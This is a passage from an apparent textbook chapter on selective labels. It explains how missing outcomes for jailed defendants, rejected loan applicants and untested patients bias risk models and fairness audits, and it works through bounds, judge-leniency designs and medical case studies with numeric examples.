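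The same gap in the data prevents a fairness audit. Suppose the audit compares the share of harmless defendants, those who would not be rearrested, whom the judges release in each group. In group 1, 56% of defendants are both released and harmless, and between 56% and 86% are harmless overall, so the judges release between 65% and 100% of harmless defendants. In group 2, they release between 88% and 100%. The judges might treat harmless defendants in both groups alike, or they might be much harsher on those in group 1.

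### What ignorable selection would add

If selection is ignorable, each range narrows to a single number. If it is ignorable without conditioning on any features, the jailed people within each group would have been rearrested at the same rate as those released, so the overall rearrest rate would be 20% in both groups.

Accounting for a feature can change the estimated rearrest rate. Suppose half of group 1 has missed a court date before. Judges release 50% of this half, and police rearrest 38% of those released. In the other half, judges release 90%, and police rearrest 10% of those released. These figures reproduce the totals in the table. If selection is ignorable given this feature, the rearrest rate for the whole group is the average of 38% and 10%, or 24%. The 20% figure was too low because people who had never missed a court date were over-represented among those released.

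The assumption is hard to defend here because judges are supposed to base release on the outcome they predict. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) stress that the people who decide which labels exist are themselves trying to predict those labels. If judges make good use of what they see in court, jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with the same file, and 24% is still too low. Judges may also require stronger evidence of low risk from one group than from the other. The released members of that group will then be unusually safe for their records, and a model trained on them will understate the group's risk.

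However, judges may have private information without using it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Random overrides would not violate ignorability, because they are unrelated to the outcome. But a judge who consistently misreads an informative sign violates it as much as one who reads the sign correctly.

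Weighting, the usual correction under ignorable selection, also fails for kinds of defendant whom judges never release. In New York City, judges almost always deny bail in cases of murder, kidnapping and arson. For such cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' decision as the missing label when experts agree so consistently that an analyst can predict the decision with near certainty. A defendant whom any judge would jail is then labelled as someone who would have offended. This is reasonable if the judges agree because the danger is obvious, but it adds bias to the training data if they agree because of a shared prejudice.

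A medical study, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), also relies on experts but keeps their guesses separate from known outcomes. It applies standard accuracy measures to patients whose outcome is certain, and compares predictions for the other patients with clinicians' guesses about whether those patients would have recovered. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all methods for filling in missing labels depend on unverifiable assumptions.

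### Contraction: jailing more people on paper

Judges differ in how many people they release, and many courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Two judges in such a court see similar defendants, so a lenient judge's cases show what happens to people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to compare a model with human judges, in a method they call contraction:

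1. Take all the cases of the most lenient judge.
2. Leave everyone this judge jailed in jail.
3. Rank the people this judge released by the model's predicted risk.
4. Move the riskiest of them to jail on paper, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the misconduct among those still free, divide by all the lenient judge's cases, and compare the result with the stricter judge's figure.

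Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each see 1,000 members of group 1. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 176 are rearrested. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 108 are rearrested. Now suppose the model is used to choose 200 of the lenient judge's 800 releases to detain hypothetically. If 90 of those 200 are among the 176 who were rearrested, 86 rearrests remain among the 600 still free. That is 8.6% of all cases, compared with 10.8% for the strict judge. The strict judge's 200 extra detentions prevented 68 rearrests, while the model's would have prevented 90.

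The calculation doesn't require guessing anyone's outcome, so it is valid whatever private information the judges used, provided that the two judges see comparable defendants. It identifies the performance of a combined procedure, in which the lenient judge jails some people and the model then jails more. Treating the result as the performance of the model alone also requires assuming that the model would have jailed everyone the lenient judge did. Contraction can't evaluate a release rate above the lenient judge's 80%, and it uses only one judge's cases, which may be few.

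Random assignment identifies one more comparison. A judge's errors are the harmless people she jails and the dangerous people she releases. The first number equals all the harmless people minus those she released, so her error rate is

(1 − q) − (released and harmless) + (released and rearrested),

where q is the group's full rate. Nobody knows q, but it is the same for both judges and cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. The strict judge's error rate is (1 − q) − 49.2% + 10.8%, and the lenient judge's is (1 − q) − 62.4% + 17.6%. The lenient judge therefore makes fewer errors, by 6.4 percentage points. The ranking would reverse if releasing a dangerous person were more than about twice as bad as jailing a harmless one.

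The same cancellation can be used to test whether an algorithm helps. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with AI assistance in only one arm. The comparison requires that a person's outcome depend only on the decision about that person, not on how that decision was made or on decisions about other people.

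Economists call the choice of judge an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects who is released but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses this framework to derive conditions under which a classifier's error in the whole population can be identified exactly. When those conditions fail, it gives the tightest possible bounds on that error.

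### Would an algorithm jail better than judges?

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this question using New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges had released about 74% of defendants. They trained a model on the released defendants and used it to rank all defendants by risk. In their main results, "crime" means failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law tells judges to consider. In one simulation, following the model's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

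These large gains are not all equally well supported. Jailing 41.9% fewer people means releasing many whom the judges jailed and whose behaviour nobody observed. The simulation fills in their outcomes from released defendants with similar files, which assumes ignorable selection. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that the files omit, the real gains would be smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also compared lenient and strict judges, as in contraction. That check is more secure, but it only shows that a model can better choose whom to jail beyond those a lenient judge already jails. It can't show how many of the lenient judge's own detainees would have been safe to release.

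Judges may also have aims that the model's label leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues mention violent crime and racial inequity as examples. A judge who jails someone with a low risk of missing court may be trying to prevent something else, and a comparison based on court appearances would count the decision as a mistake.

### From lenient judges to everyone

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use differences between judges to estimate what each racial group's misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released. If a judge received cases at random and released nearly everybody, the misconduct rate among the people she released from each group would be close to the rate for the whole group. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from how misconduct rates vary with release rates among real judges to a release rate of 100%.

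The next table splits the averages for the two groups among three judges with equal caseloads (the figures are rounded).

| | Group 1: released | Group 1: rearrested, among released | Group 2: released | Group 2: rearrested, among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60% | 18% | 85% | 19.5% |
| Middle judge | 70% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Lenient judge | 80% | 22% | 95% | 20.5% |
| Straight line extended to 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 21% |

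Random assignment already narrows the worst-case ranges, because only the people the lenient judge jailed have unknown outcomes. The full rate is between 17.6% and 37.6% in group 1, and between 19.5% and 24.5% in group 2. These ranges still overlap, so they don't show which group is riskier. The straight-line estimates are 26% for group 1 and 21% for group 2, which makes group 1 riskier.

The accuracy of the line's estimate depends on the people no judge in the table releases. For group 1, the line implies that 42% of those the lenient judge jailed would have been rearrested. If the true figure were 70%, the group's full rate would be 31.6%, and the three judges' results would look exactly the same. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the estimate. If 21% is right for group 2, group 1 could be safer only if the lenient judge had jailed its safer defendants, so that fewer than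 17% of them would have been rearrested, compared with 22% of those she released.

A group's full rate is the only missing number needed to audit the judges. Across all three judges, 14% of group 1 are released and rearrested, and 56% are released and not rearrested. If the full rate is 26%, judges release 14/26, or 54%, of the people who would be rearrested, and 56/74, or 76%, of those who would not. For group 2, the figures are 86% and 91%. Judges are therefore harsher on group 1 among people who would behave the same way. Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps between the groups, weighting them by how common each kind of person is among all defendants. With groups of equal size, this gives 19.3 of the 20 percentage points between the groups' release rates. The other 0.7 points arise because group 1 is riskier.

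Arnold and colleagues started from all 1,458,056 arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, by 6.8 percentage points. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, arose because judges treated white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently. At least 87% of judges treated the two groups unequally in this sense, and the gap was larger among stricter judges. When the researchers also held criminal history and type of crime constant, the 4.2 points shrank by 17%. They prefer the 4.2-point figure because a judge may disadvantage Black defendants by giving weight to records that uneven policing has shaped.

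This result holds only if judges receive cases as if at random, the extrapolation has the right shape, and misconduct is the right measure of what judges may lawfully consider. Arnold and colleagues found similar results with several extrapolations and definitions of misconduct. Their method doesn't require a model of how judges think or the assumption that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would. But it identifies averages for whole groups, not the true function q(x, a), so a court can't use it to decide which individuals to release.

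The approach can be extended to audits of algorithms. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, show that such an audit needs four unknown numbers. Two are the shares of white and Black defendants who are qualified for release, meaning that they would not commit misconduct. The others are the covariances, within each race, between being qualified and receiving a recommendation for release. For each race,

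share of qualified people recommended = share of all people recommended + covariance / share qualified.

With all four numbers, an auditor can check equal opportunity for the whole population, including people whom judges jailed.

### Limiting what judges could know

A court may have too few judges for extrapolation, or may not assign cases at random. An analyst can then choose an assumption between ignorable selection and none at all. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how much the average outcome may differ between selected and unselected people with the same features. If the jailed are at least d and at most D more likely to be rearrested than the released, then

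m + (1 − s) · d ≤ q ≤ m + (1 − s) · D.

Setting both limits to zero gives ignorable selection, and the widest possible limits give the worst-case range. In the example, suppose the jailed are between 0 and 20 percentage points riskier than the released. The full rate is then between 20% and 26% in group 1 and between 20% and 22% in group 2, so group 1 is probably not much safer than group 2 but may not be riskier either. If the difference is instead assumed to be between 10 and 20 points in both groups, the same data give ranges of 23–26% and 21–22%, and group 1 is definitely riskier.

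Rambachan and colleagues derive similar bounds for measures of model performance, including true and false positive rates. They applied the method to loan applications at a large Australian financial institution, where changing the limits meaningfully changed the predicted default risks and the comparison of credit scores across groups. In lending, either side can have private information, since applicants may know their own prospects when they decide whether to accept a loan.

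Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, suggest setting these limits by comparison with recorded features. They study the gender wage gap, where some people's wages are missing, and prove that the error from an unrecorded factor is at most the product of a scale computed from the data, the strength of the factor's link to the outcome, and the strength of its link to selection. For bail, an analyst could measure how strongly past missed court dates are linked to release and to misconduct, then assume that nothing a judge sees in the courtroom is more strongly linked to either. This assumption is concrete enough for people who know the court to dispute, but a judge's impression could still matter more than anything on file.

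### Comparing an algorithm with all its alternatives

Regulators often need to know how well an algorithm performs and whether a better one exists. US employment law, for example, can prohibit a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes each possible algorithm by its loss (such as its error rate) in each of two groups and by a measure of unfairness between them. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other does at least as well on all three numbers and better on at least one.

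Without assumptions about how judges choose whom to release, the data only partially identify the frontier. Liu and colleagues analyse this case for yes-or-no outcomes, measuring accuracy by the error rate and unfairness by departures from demographic parity. The unfairness measure does not depend on the labels, so only the error rates are uncertain. To test an existing algorithm, they fill in each missing label with the algorithm's own prediction, which assumes that it is right about everyone whose outcome is unobserved. If a rival algorithm makes fewer errors even under this assumption, it makes fewer errors whatever the missing labels are.

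Suppose an algorithm predicts misconduct for every defendant in some category. Judges released 80% of them, and 10% of those released committed misconduct. The algorithm was therefore wrong for at least 72% of the category. Predicting good behaviour for everyone would have been wrong for at least 8% and at most 28%, the maximum if all the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. Predicting good behaviour is therefore more accurate. If judges had released only 40%, with the same rate of misconduct, the algorithm would have been wrong for at least 36% and the opposite prediction for between 4% and 64%, so we could not tell which was more accurate.

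When an algorithm fails the test, Liu and colleagues construct a single replacement that has a lower error rate in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. This guarantee requires that, for every combination of features, the people who share it include members of both groups and some with each observed outcome. The condition fails if judges never release people with certain features. An algorithm that passes the test is on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing labels, but may not be on it for the true labels.

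The frontier is point identified if selection is ignorable and everyone has some chance of being selected. Liu and colleagues can then use any measure of loss, and they provide an estimator and a formal test for less discriminatory alternatives. They warn that ignorability may fail when decision-makers use "soft information" from interviews or documents that is missing from the data. Their October 2026 draft leaves the corresponding test for unrestricted selection, and applications to real data, to later work.

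### Paying to observe

An institution can also create some of the missing labels by accepting people it would normally reject. A bank, for example, learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, study a lender that starts with biased data and updates its estimates as loans succeed or fail. They prove that if the lender learns only from applicants above its cut-off, it will overestimate the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because its new data leaves out the low scorers of both kinds.

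Accepting applicants below the cut-off at random, whatever their scores, would correct the estimates, but the bank would lend to some people with almost no chance of repaying. Yang and colleagues instead add a floor below the cut-off. The bank accepts everyone above the cut-off, nobody below the floor, and people in between with a small probability ε. When updating its estimates, it includes each case above the cut-off with the same probability ε, so that high scorers are not over-represented.

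The floor depends on the bank's current beliefs about bad borrowers. Suppose it thinks that half of them score below 550 and 80% score below its cut-off of 600. It sets the floor at the score below which it expects 20% of them to fall, so that 550 is the expected median for bad borrowers between the floor and the cut-off. If most of the bad borrowers it then observes in that band score below 550, the bank lowers its estimate of the median. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if each score distribution has a single peak and the bank is wrong about only one number in each, such as the median.

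Within the band, a lottery decides who gets a loan, so selection among people with the same score is ignorable by design. Below the floor, the bank still observes no outcomes and relies on the assumed shape of the distribution. Yang and colleagues show that imposing a fairness rule can speed up the correction for one group and slow it down for another.

The experiment can be expensive. If 10,000 applicants fall in the band and the bank accepts 5% of them, it makes 500 extra loans. Suppose 40% of these borrowers default, at a loss of $4,000 each, and the rest earn the bank $800 each. The experiment then costs $560,000 and estimates the default rate in the band to within about four percentage points. Borrowers who default are left with debt and a damaged credit record, while much of the benefit goes to later applicants. Two applicants with the same score also receive different decisions by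 chance, although both would have been refused without the experiment.

In a bail court, such an experiment would put potential victims of crime at risk, and they never agreed to take part. Refusing to experiment also does harm if courts keep jailing people who would have been safe to release, because the courts will never discover the mistake. Courts that randomly assign cases to lenient and strict judges already run an unplanned experiment of this kind, since some defendants go free only if they are assigned a lenient judge. This produces outcomes only for defendants whom at least one judge would release. To learn about the others, a court would have to release some defendants whom all its judges now jail.

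## Medical diagnosis: disease recorded only in those tested

A diagnosis usually depends on a test, but researchers who train models on hospital records often label every untested patient as healthy. Jailed defendants are not mistaken for people who stayed out of trouble in this way, because courts know whom they jailed. Many models of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, take their labels from definitions that require a laboratory result, so a patient without one counts as free of sepsis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that researchers usually label untested patients as healthy because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small share of patients who get tests.

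Let S be 1 if a doctor tests the patient, and suppose the test is always right. The recorded label Ỹ is then 1 only for patients who are both ill and tested, so

r(x, a) = q(x, a) × P(S = 1 | x, a, Y = 1).

The last factor is the share of ill patients whom doctors test. If this share is 80% in one group and 60% in another, the recorded disease rates will be in a ratio of four to three even when the true rates are equal, and the label column will not show that any values are missing.

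### How unequal testing is

Chang and colleagues (2022) call any difference between groups in overall testing rates "disparate censorship". The group tested less may simply be healthier, so such a difference does not by itself show undertesting, which is a lower testing rate among patients at the same risk.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency visits at teaching hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, doctors ordered a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits by White patients and 60.5% of visits by Black patients. But the White patients were older, and triage nurses had rated them as more urgent on average, so the researchers paired visits by patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and triage score.

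| Test ordered (Boston, matched visits) | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The results in Ann Arbor were similar. Most of the raw gap in testing disappears after matching, and the direction of the remaining gap depends on the test. Blood cultures help to define sepsis, and troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, helps to define a heart attack. If the ratio of Black to White patients' testing rates is the same among the ill as among other patients, the hospital's records would understate Black patients' sepsis by about 8% relative to White patients', and overstate their heart attacks by about 12%. The study cannot check this assumption, because it cannot measure the testing rate among the ill, which the formula above requires.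 Doctors might find every ill patient in both groups and differ only in how many healthy patients they test, in which case neither error would arise.

### When unequal testing makes a model unfair

Missed cases can make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's, but they don't always. Chang and colleagues (2022) work out when this happens, assuming that the features fully determine who is ill. If two groups have the same distribution of features, and the features predict illness equally well in both, the model can't distinguish the groups, so it performs equally well on each even if doctors undertest one of them.

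When one group's features put it at higher risk, it matters which group doctors undertest. Consider a range of symptoms in which every patient is ill. At the milder end of the range, half the patients belong to the higher-risk group, and at the more severe end 80% do. Suppose doctors test every lower-risk patient in the range and no higher-risk ones. The recorded rate of illness then falls from 50% to 20% as symptoms get worse, and a model will learn the wrong order. If doctors instead neglect the lower-risk group, the recorded rate rises from 50% to 80%, which is the right order. In the researchers' simulations, the difference in AUC between the groups grew as doctors increasingly undertested the higher-risk group. It never exceeded 0.01 when they undertested the other group, even when they missed almost all of its cases. (The AUC measures ranking accuracy, as in the COMPAS case, and medical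 papers often call it the AUROC.)

The symptoms that best indicate a disease can also differ between groups, as they may between women and men for heart disease. The ranking of patients by risk within a group stays correct if doctors are more likely to test the patients in that group whose true risk is higher. If doctors look for men's symptoms in everyone, they will miss some of the women at highest risk, and the ranking of women becomes less accurate. In simulations, the gap between groups widened as the doctors' testing rule diverged from one group's true pattern of illness.

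### Filling in labels for the untested

An analyst who knows who had a test can discard everyone else. This works if

P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | x),

which Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, derive from a causal model. In that model, testing may depend on features and group, but among people with the same features and group it is unrelated to illness. Group membership also has no effect on illness once the features are known. This is ignorable selection, with the added condition that q does not depend on a. If every kind of patient also has some chance of a test, unlimited data on tested patients would determine q. Real files are finite, and a model trained on them has to guess about the kinds of patient whom doctors rarely test.

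Chang and Wiens use the untested patients as well, by means of expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses:

1. Train a model f on the tested patients to predict illness from features.
2. Train a second model on everyone to predict, from features and group, whether a doctor will order a test. Call its prediction t and leave it fixed.
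3. Give each tested patient the real result as a label Q, and each untested patient f's current prediction.
4. Refit f on everyone, minimising L(Q, f) + Q × L(Ỹ, f × t), where L is a loss that grows as the prediction moves away from the label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

In step 4, the first term pulls f towards the labels. The product f × t in the second term is the predicted chance that a patient is both ill and tested, and so recorded as positive. For untested patients Ỹ is 0, so this term lowers f, most strongly where tests are common. For an untested patient with a provisional label of 50%, f falls to about 37% if doctors test 80% of such patients, but only to 47% if they test 20%. Predictions for patients from an undertested group therefore fall less, which offsets some of the bias.

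The outputs are better for ranking patients than for estimating their risk. For a tested patient who is ill, both terms of the loss fall as the prediction rises, so each such patient counts twice. If 20% of the tested patients with some set of features are ill, the loss on those patients is smallest at a prediction of 33%.

Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated patients. In their main example, doctors tested a quarter of all patients and were twice as likely to test the group in which the illness was half as common. They measured unfairness as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The method's median gap was 0.030, slightly smaller than the next best method's 0.034. Its median AUC was 0.787, far above the 0.657 of a model that treats untested patients as healthy, but below the 0.815 of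 a model trained only on tested patients. However, across different simulated relations between features and illness, the AUC of the model trained only on tested patients fell as low as 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method's fairness advantage disappeared when doctors were more likely to test the group with more illness. When tests were common, training on tested patients was enough, and when tests were very rare, every method left large gaps.

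The second experiment used 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. Chang and Wiens treated the recorded sepsis labels as correct, hid some of them according to simulated testing policies, and trained on the rest. The method had the highest median AUC, 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than its 0.105, although one of these had an AUC of 0.342, worse than guessing. In both experiments a formula chose whom to test, so doctors' unrecorded impressions could not influence the choice and violate the assumption. The results therefore show how well the method works with scarce and uneven labels when selection is ignorable, which is the easier case.

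### When the file lists only confirmed cases

Many medical datasets list only confirmed cases and don't record who was tested. Learning from such data, known as positive-unlabelled learning, requires an assumption about which positives get a label. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) distinguishes three possibilities. If positives are "selected completely at random", doctors find every case with the same probability c. If they are "selected at random", the probability depends on recorded features but on nothing else related to illness. In the third case, selection depends on the illness even among people with the same features.

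According to Bekker and Davis, most methods rely on the first assumption. Under this assumption, r = c × q, as in the clinic example, so one outside number is enough to recover q. That number could come from existing knowledge of how common the disease is, or from checking a small random sample of patients (*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, 2018). But the assumption holds only if doctors find mild cases as often as severe ones.

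Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, call the second assumption much more realistic and offer a statistical test of the first. Their test compares the real labels with artificial ones generated to satisfy the first assumption. Such a test cannot determine from the file alone whether the first assumption holds, because some constant c always fits, as it did for the clinic. To reject a constant c, an analyst must also assume something about who is ill.

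Comparing a condition's prevalence between groups can require less information than estimating its prevalence in each group. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when its prevalence in either is unknown. They assume that there are no false positives, that doctors find the same share of cases within a group whatever the patients' symptoms, and that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill whatever their group. Then the probability of a recorded diagnosis is r(x, a) = c(a) × q(x), where c(a) is the detection rate in group a and q(x) is the probability of illness given symptoms x. Comparing r across groups for patients with the same symptoms therefore gives the ratio of the groups' detection rates.

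| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with mild symptoms | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, recorded positive | 15 (3%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients with severe symptoms | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, recorded positive | 60 (12%) | 48 (24%) |
| All recorded positives | 75 | 96 |

Group B has more recorded cases than group A, 96 to 75. But its recorded rate is twice A's at each level of symptoms, so by the method's estimate, a case in B is twice as likely to be diagnosed. Doubling A's count to correct for this gives 150 cases, which makes the condition 1.56 times as common in A as in B. The true totals could be 150 and 96, or both could be larger by the same factor.

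The same data also fit a second scenario, in which doctors diagnose the same share of cases in both groups, and people in B are twice as likely to be ill as people in A with the same symptoms. The disease is then 1.28 times as common in B. Shanmugam and Pierson recommend comparing the model with a more flexible one and checking calibration within each group. The model would pass both checks in either scenario. They also argue that if the group with more illness has a higher risk at the same symptoms, the method still identifies that group correctly and understates the disparity. That assumption holds in the second scenario, and the estimate for B relative to A (0.64) is below the true value (1.28), but an estimate below 1 wrongly implies that the disease is more common in A.

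Doctors diagnose an estimated 25% of intimate partner violence cases. Among women whom a Boston hospital admitted from its emergency department, the method estimated that such violence was about twice as common among the legally unmarried as among other patients. This estimate matches earlier research, but it still depends on the assumption that an unmarried woman and a married woman with the same injuries are equally likely to be victims.

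### Adding a known prevalence

None of these methods allows for a doctor who orders a test because the patient looks unwell in a way that the file omits. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, include such information as an unobserved quantity z. Each patient has a risk score v = β·x + z, and

P(Y = 1) = σ(v) and P(S = 1) = σ(αv + δ·x),

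where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number α measures how strongly testing follows risk. The weights δ capture everything else that affects testing, such as screening rules based on age, or racial bias.

Many combinations of these numbers fit the data about equally well, so the researchers add two facts from outside the data. The first is the prevalence of the disease. The second, which they call the expertise constraint, is that some features affect testing only through risk, so their weights in δ are zero. A patient's height, for example, should not affect whether she gets a cancer test, except by affecting her risk.

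The case study covers 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in UK Biobank, a large research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those had a breast cancer diagnosis. Without further information, the share of all the women with cancer could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. National statistics suggest 2%, and since

2% = 51% × 3% + 49% × u,

the rate u among the untested must be about 1%. This is an average over all untested women. How their risk varies with age or genes still depends on the form of the model and on the expertise constraint.

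With the prevalence fixed, the model's predicted cancer risk rose with age. Without that constraint, predicted risk first rose and then fell, which contradicts decades of medical evidence. Britain invites women to routine screening from the age of 50, so those who have a mammogram earlier tend to have a particular reason. The predictions were also consistent with later diagnoses among untested women. Of those who returned for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had since developed cancer, against 1.6% of the lowest fifth.

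The answer is sensitive to the prevalence supplied. If the true prevalence among these women were 3%, u would also be 3%, and tested and untested women would on average be equally at risk. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, who may differ from the national population. A single overall prevalence also doesn't determine how the undiagnosed cases divide between groups. Prevalence figures for each group would help, provided they aren't based on the same unequal diagnoses. The model estimated that Black and Asian women were less likely to get a mammogram than their risk warranted, but there were so few of them that the intervals around both estimates included zero.

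### Disease that the model's input cannot show

Ignoring what doctors know can shift the estimated risks and, worse, reverse their ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows this reversal for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms of the syndrome change the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while others can leave it normal. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterization, an invasive examination of the arteries, and choose patients for it partly on the basis of symptoms and blood tests that an ECG-only model does not receive.

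Suppose 10% of patients have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot show. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 90% of those who have it, because of their symptoms, and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the invisible disease and 90 of them get tested, while another 90 come from the 900 without it. The invisible disease therefore affects 50% of the tested patients. Among the 820 untested patients it affects 10, or about 1%. In general, with π for the prevalence, and g and h for the testing rates with and without the disease,

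odds among the tested = π/(1 − π) × g/h

odds among the untested = π/(1 − π) × (1 − g)/(1 − h).

Suppose doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs, regardless of symptoms. The invisible disease then affects 10% of both tested and untested patients in this group. Suppose also that the visible forms affect 5% of patients with normal ECGs and 35% of those with abnormal ones. For simplicity, assume that these shares are the same among tested and untested patients, and that nobody has both visible and invisible disease.

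| | Ill, among tested | Ill, among untested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 5% + 50% = 55% | 5% + 1% = 6% |
| Abnormal ECG | 35% + 10% = 45% | 35% + 10% = 45% |

A model that estimates risk perfectly among tested patients will rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one. That ranking is badly wrong among untested patients, the ones a doctor would want the model for. The reversal occurs only if doctors test selectively and disease goes unrecorded in untested patients.

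Schubert and colleagues simulated this mechanism with invisible disease making up 70% of cases. A model trained on tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Weighting the training data by the probability of a test given the ECG, the usual correction for ignorable selection, did not change the AUC. Weighting by the true probabilities, which also depended on what the doctor saw, raised the AUC to 0.638. Training only on the visible disease also gave 0.638.

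They then fine-tuned three existing ECG models on data from real emergency visits at a US hospital. The models learned to predict which catheterized patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days, and their AUCs on such patients were 0.740 to 0.770. The dataset also includes 65,854 visits without catheterization or a stress test. The state of those patients' arteries is unknown, so the researchers checked the predictions against major cardiac events in the next 30 days. On these visits, the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, all worse than chance. The outcomes differed as well as the patients, so the change in patients may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a model that tends to rank people who go on to have cardiac events below those who don't is no use for deciding whom to test.

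They then trained models on several definitions of the disease, using ECGs from Chinese patients who had all undergone catheterization, and applied these models to the US hospital.

| Training target | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUC for 30-day cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
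| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |

The broad definition looks best among catheterized patients and is almost useless among the untested. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to unstable angina, which restricts blood flow without detectable damage to the heart muscle and often leaves the ECG normal. Their explanation fits the broad definition well, but the AUC of 0.310 for unstable angina itself has another possible cause. In the Chinese training data, about 23% of the ECGs labelled negative for unstable angina came from patients with heart attacks, so the model could have learned to give heart-attack patterns low scores even if doctors had tested people at random. Consistent with this, it also ranked cardiac events worse than chance among catheterized patients, with an AUC of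 0.402.

Schubert and colleagues report no results by race, sex or any other sensitive attribute, but their formulas can be used to calculate the effect of unequal testing. Suppose the invisible disease is equally common in a second group, but doctors recognise its symptoms less often there and test only 50% of those who have it. Among tested patients with normal ECGs, the disease then affects 36% of the second group and 50% of the first. Among untested patients with normal ECGs, it affects 5.8% of the second group and 1.2% of the first. A model that learned from tested patients and knew each patient's group would predict a lower risk for the second group, although that group's untested patients are nearly five times as likely to have the disease.

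### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

Schubert and colleagues could at least follow untested patients for 30 days. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients whom they expect not to recover, and once those patients die, no one can tell whether the doctors were right. Counting such deaths as proof that recovery was impossible repeats the error of counting untested patients as healthy, because both treat a doctor's decision as evidence of the patient's true condition.

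Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international specialists to estimate what would have happened to 1,431 patients at one hospital if treatment had continued. The patients had died after life support was withdrawn, or from organ failure or another arrest. Usually three or more experts reviewed each case, and they gave 4,381 estimates over 1,032 hours of work. The researchers treated a 1% chance of recovery as the clinically important threshold. The experts reviewing a case all put the chance below 1% in 36% of cases, all put it at or above 1% in 16%, and disagreed in the remaining 48% (686 cases).

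Averaging conceals such disagreement. If two experts say 0% and 0.5% and a third says 10%, the average is 3.5%, which is above the threshold even though two of the three put the patient below it. More experts would make the average more stable, but it might still be wrong, and there is no outcome to check it against. The experts also knew that each patient had died, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those elsewhere. Their estimates may reflect some of the pessimism that led to the deaths.

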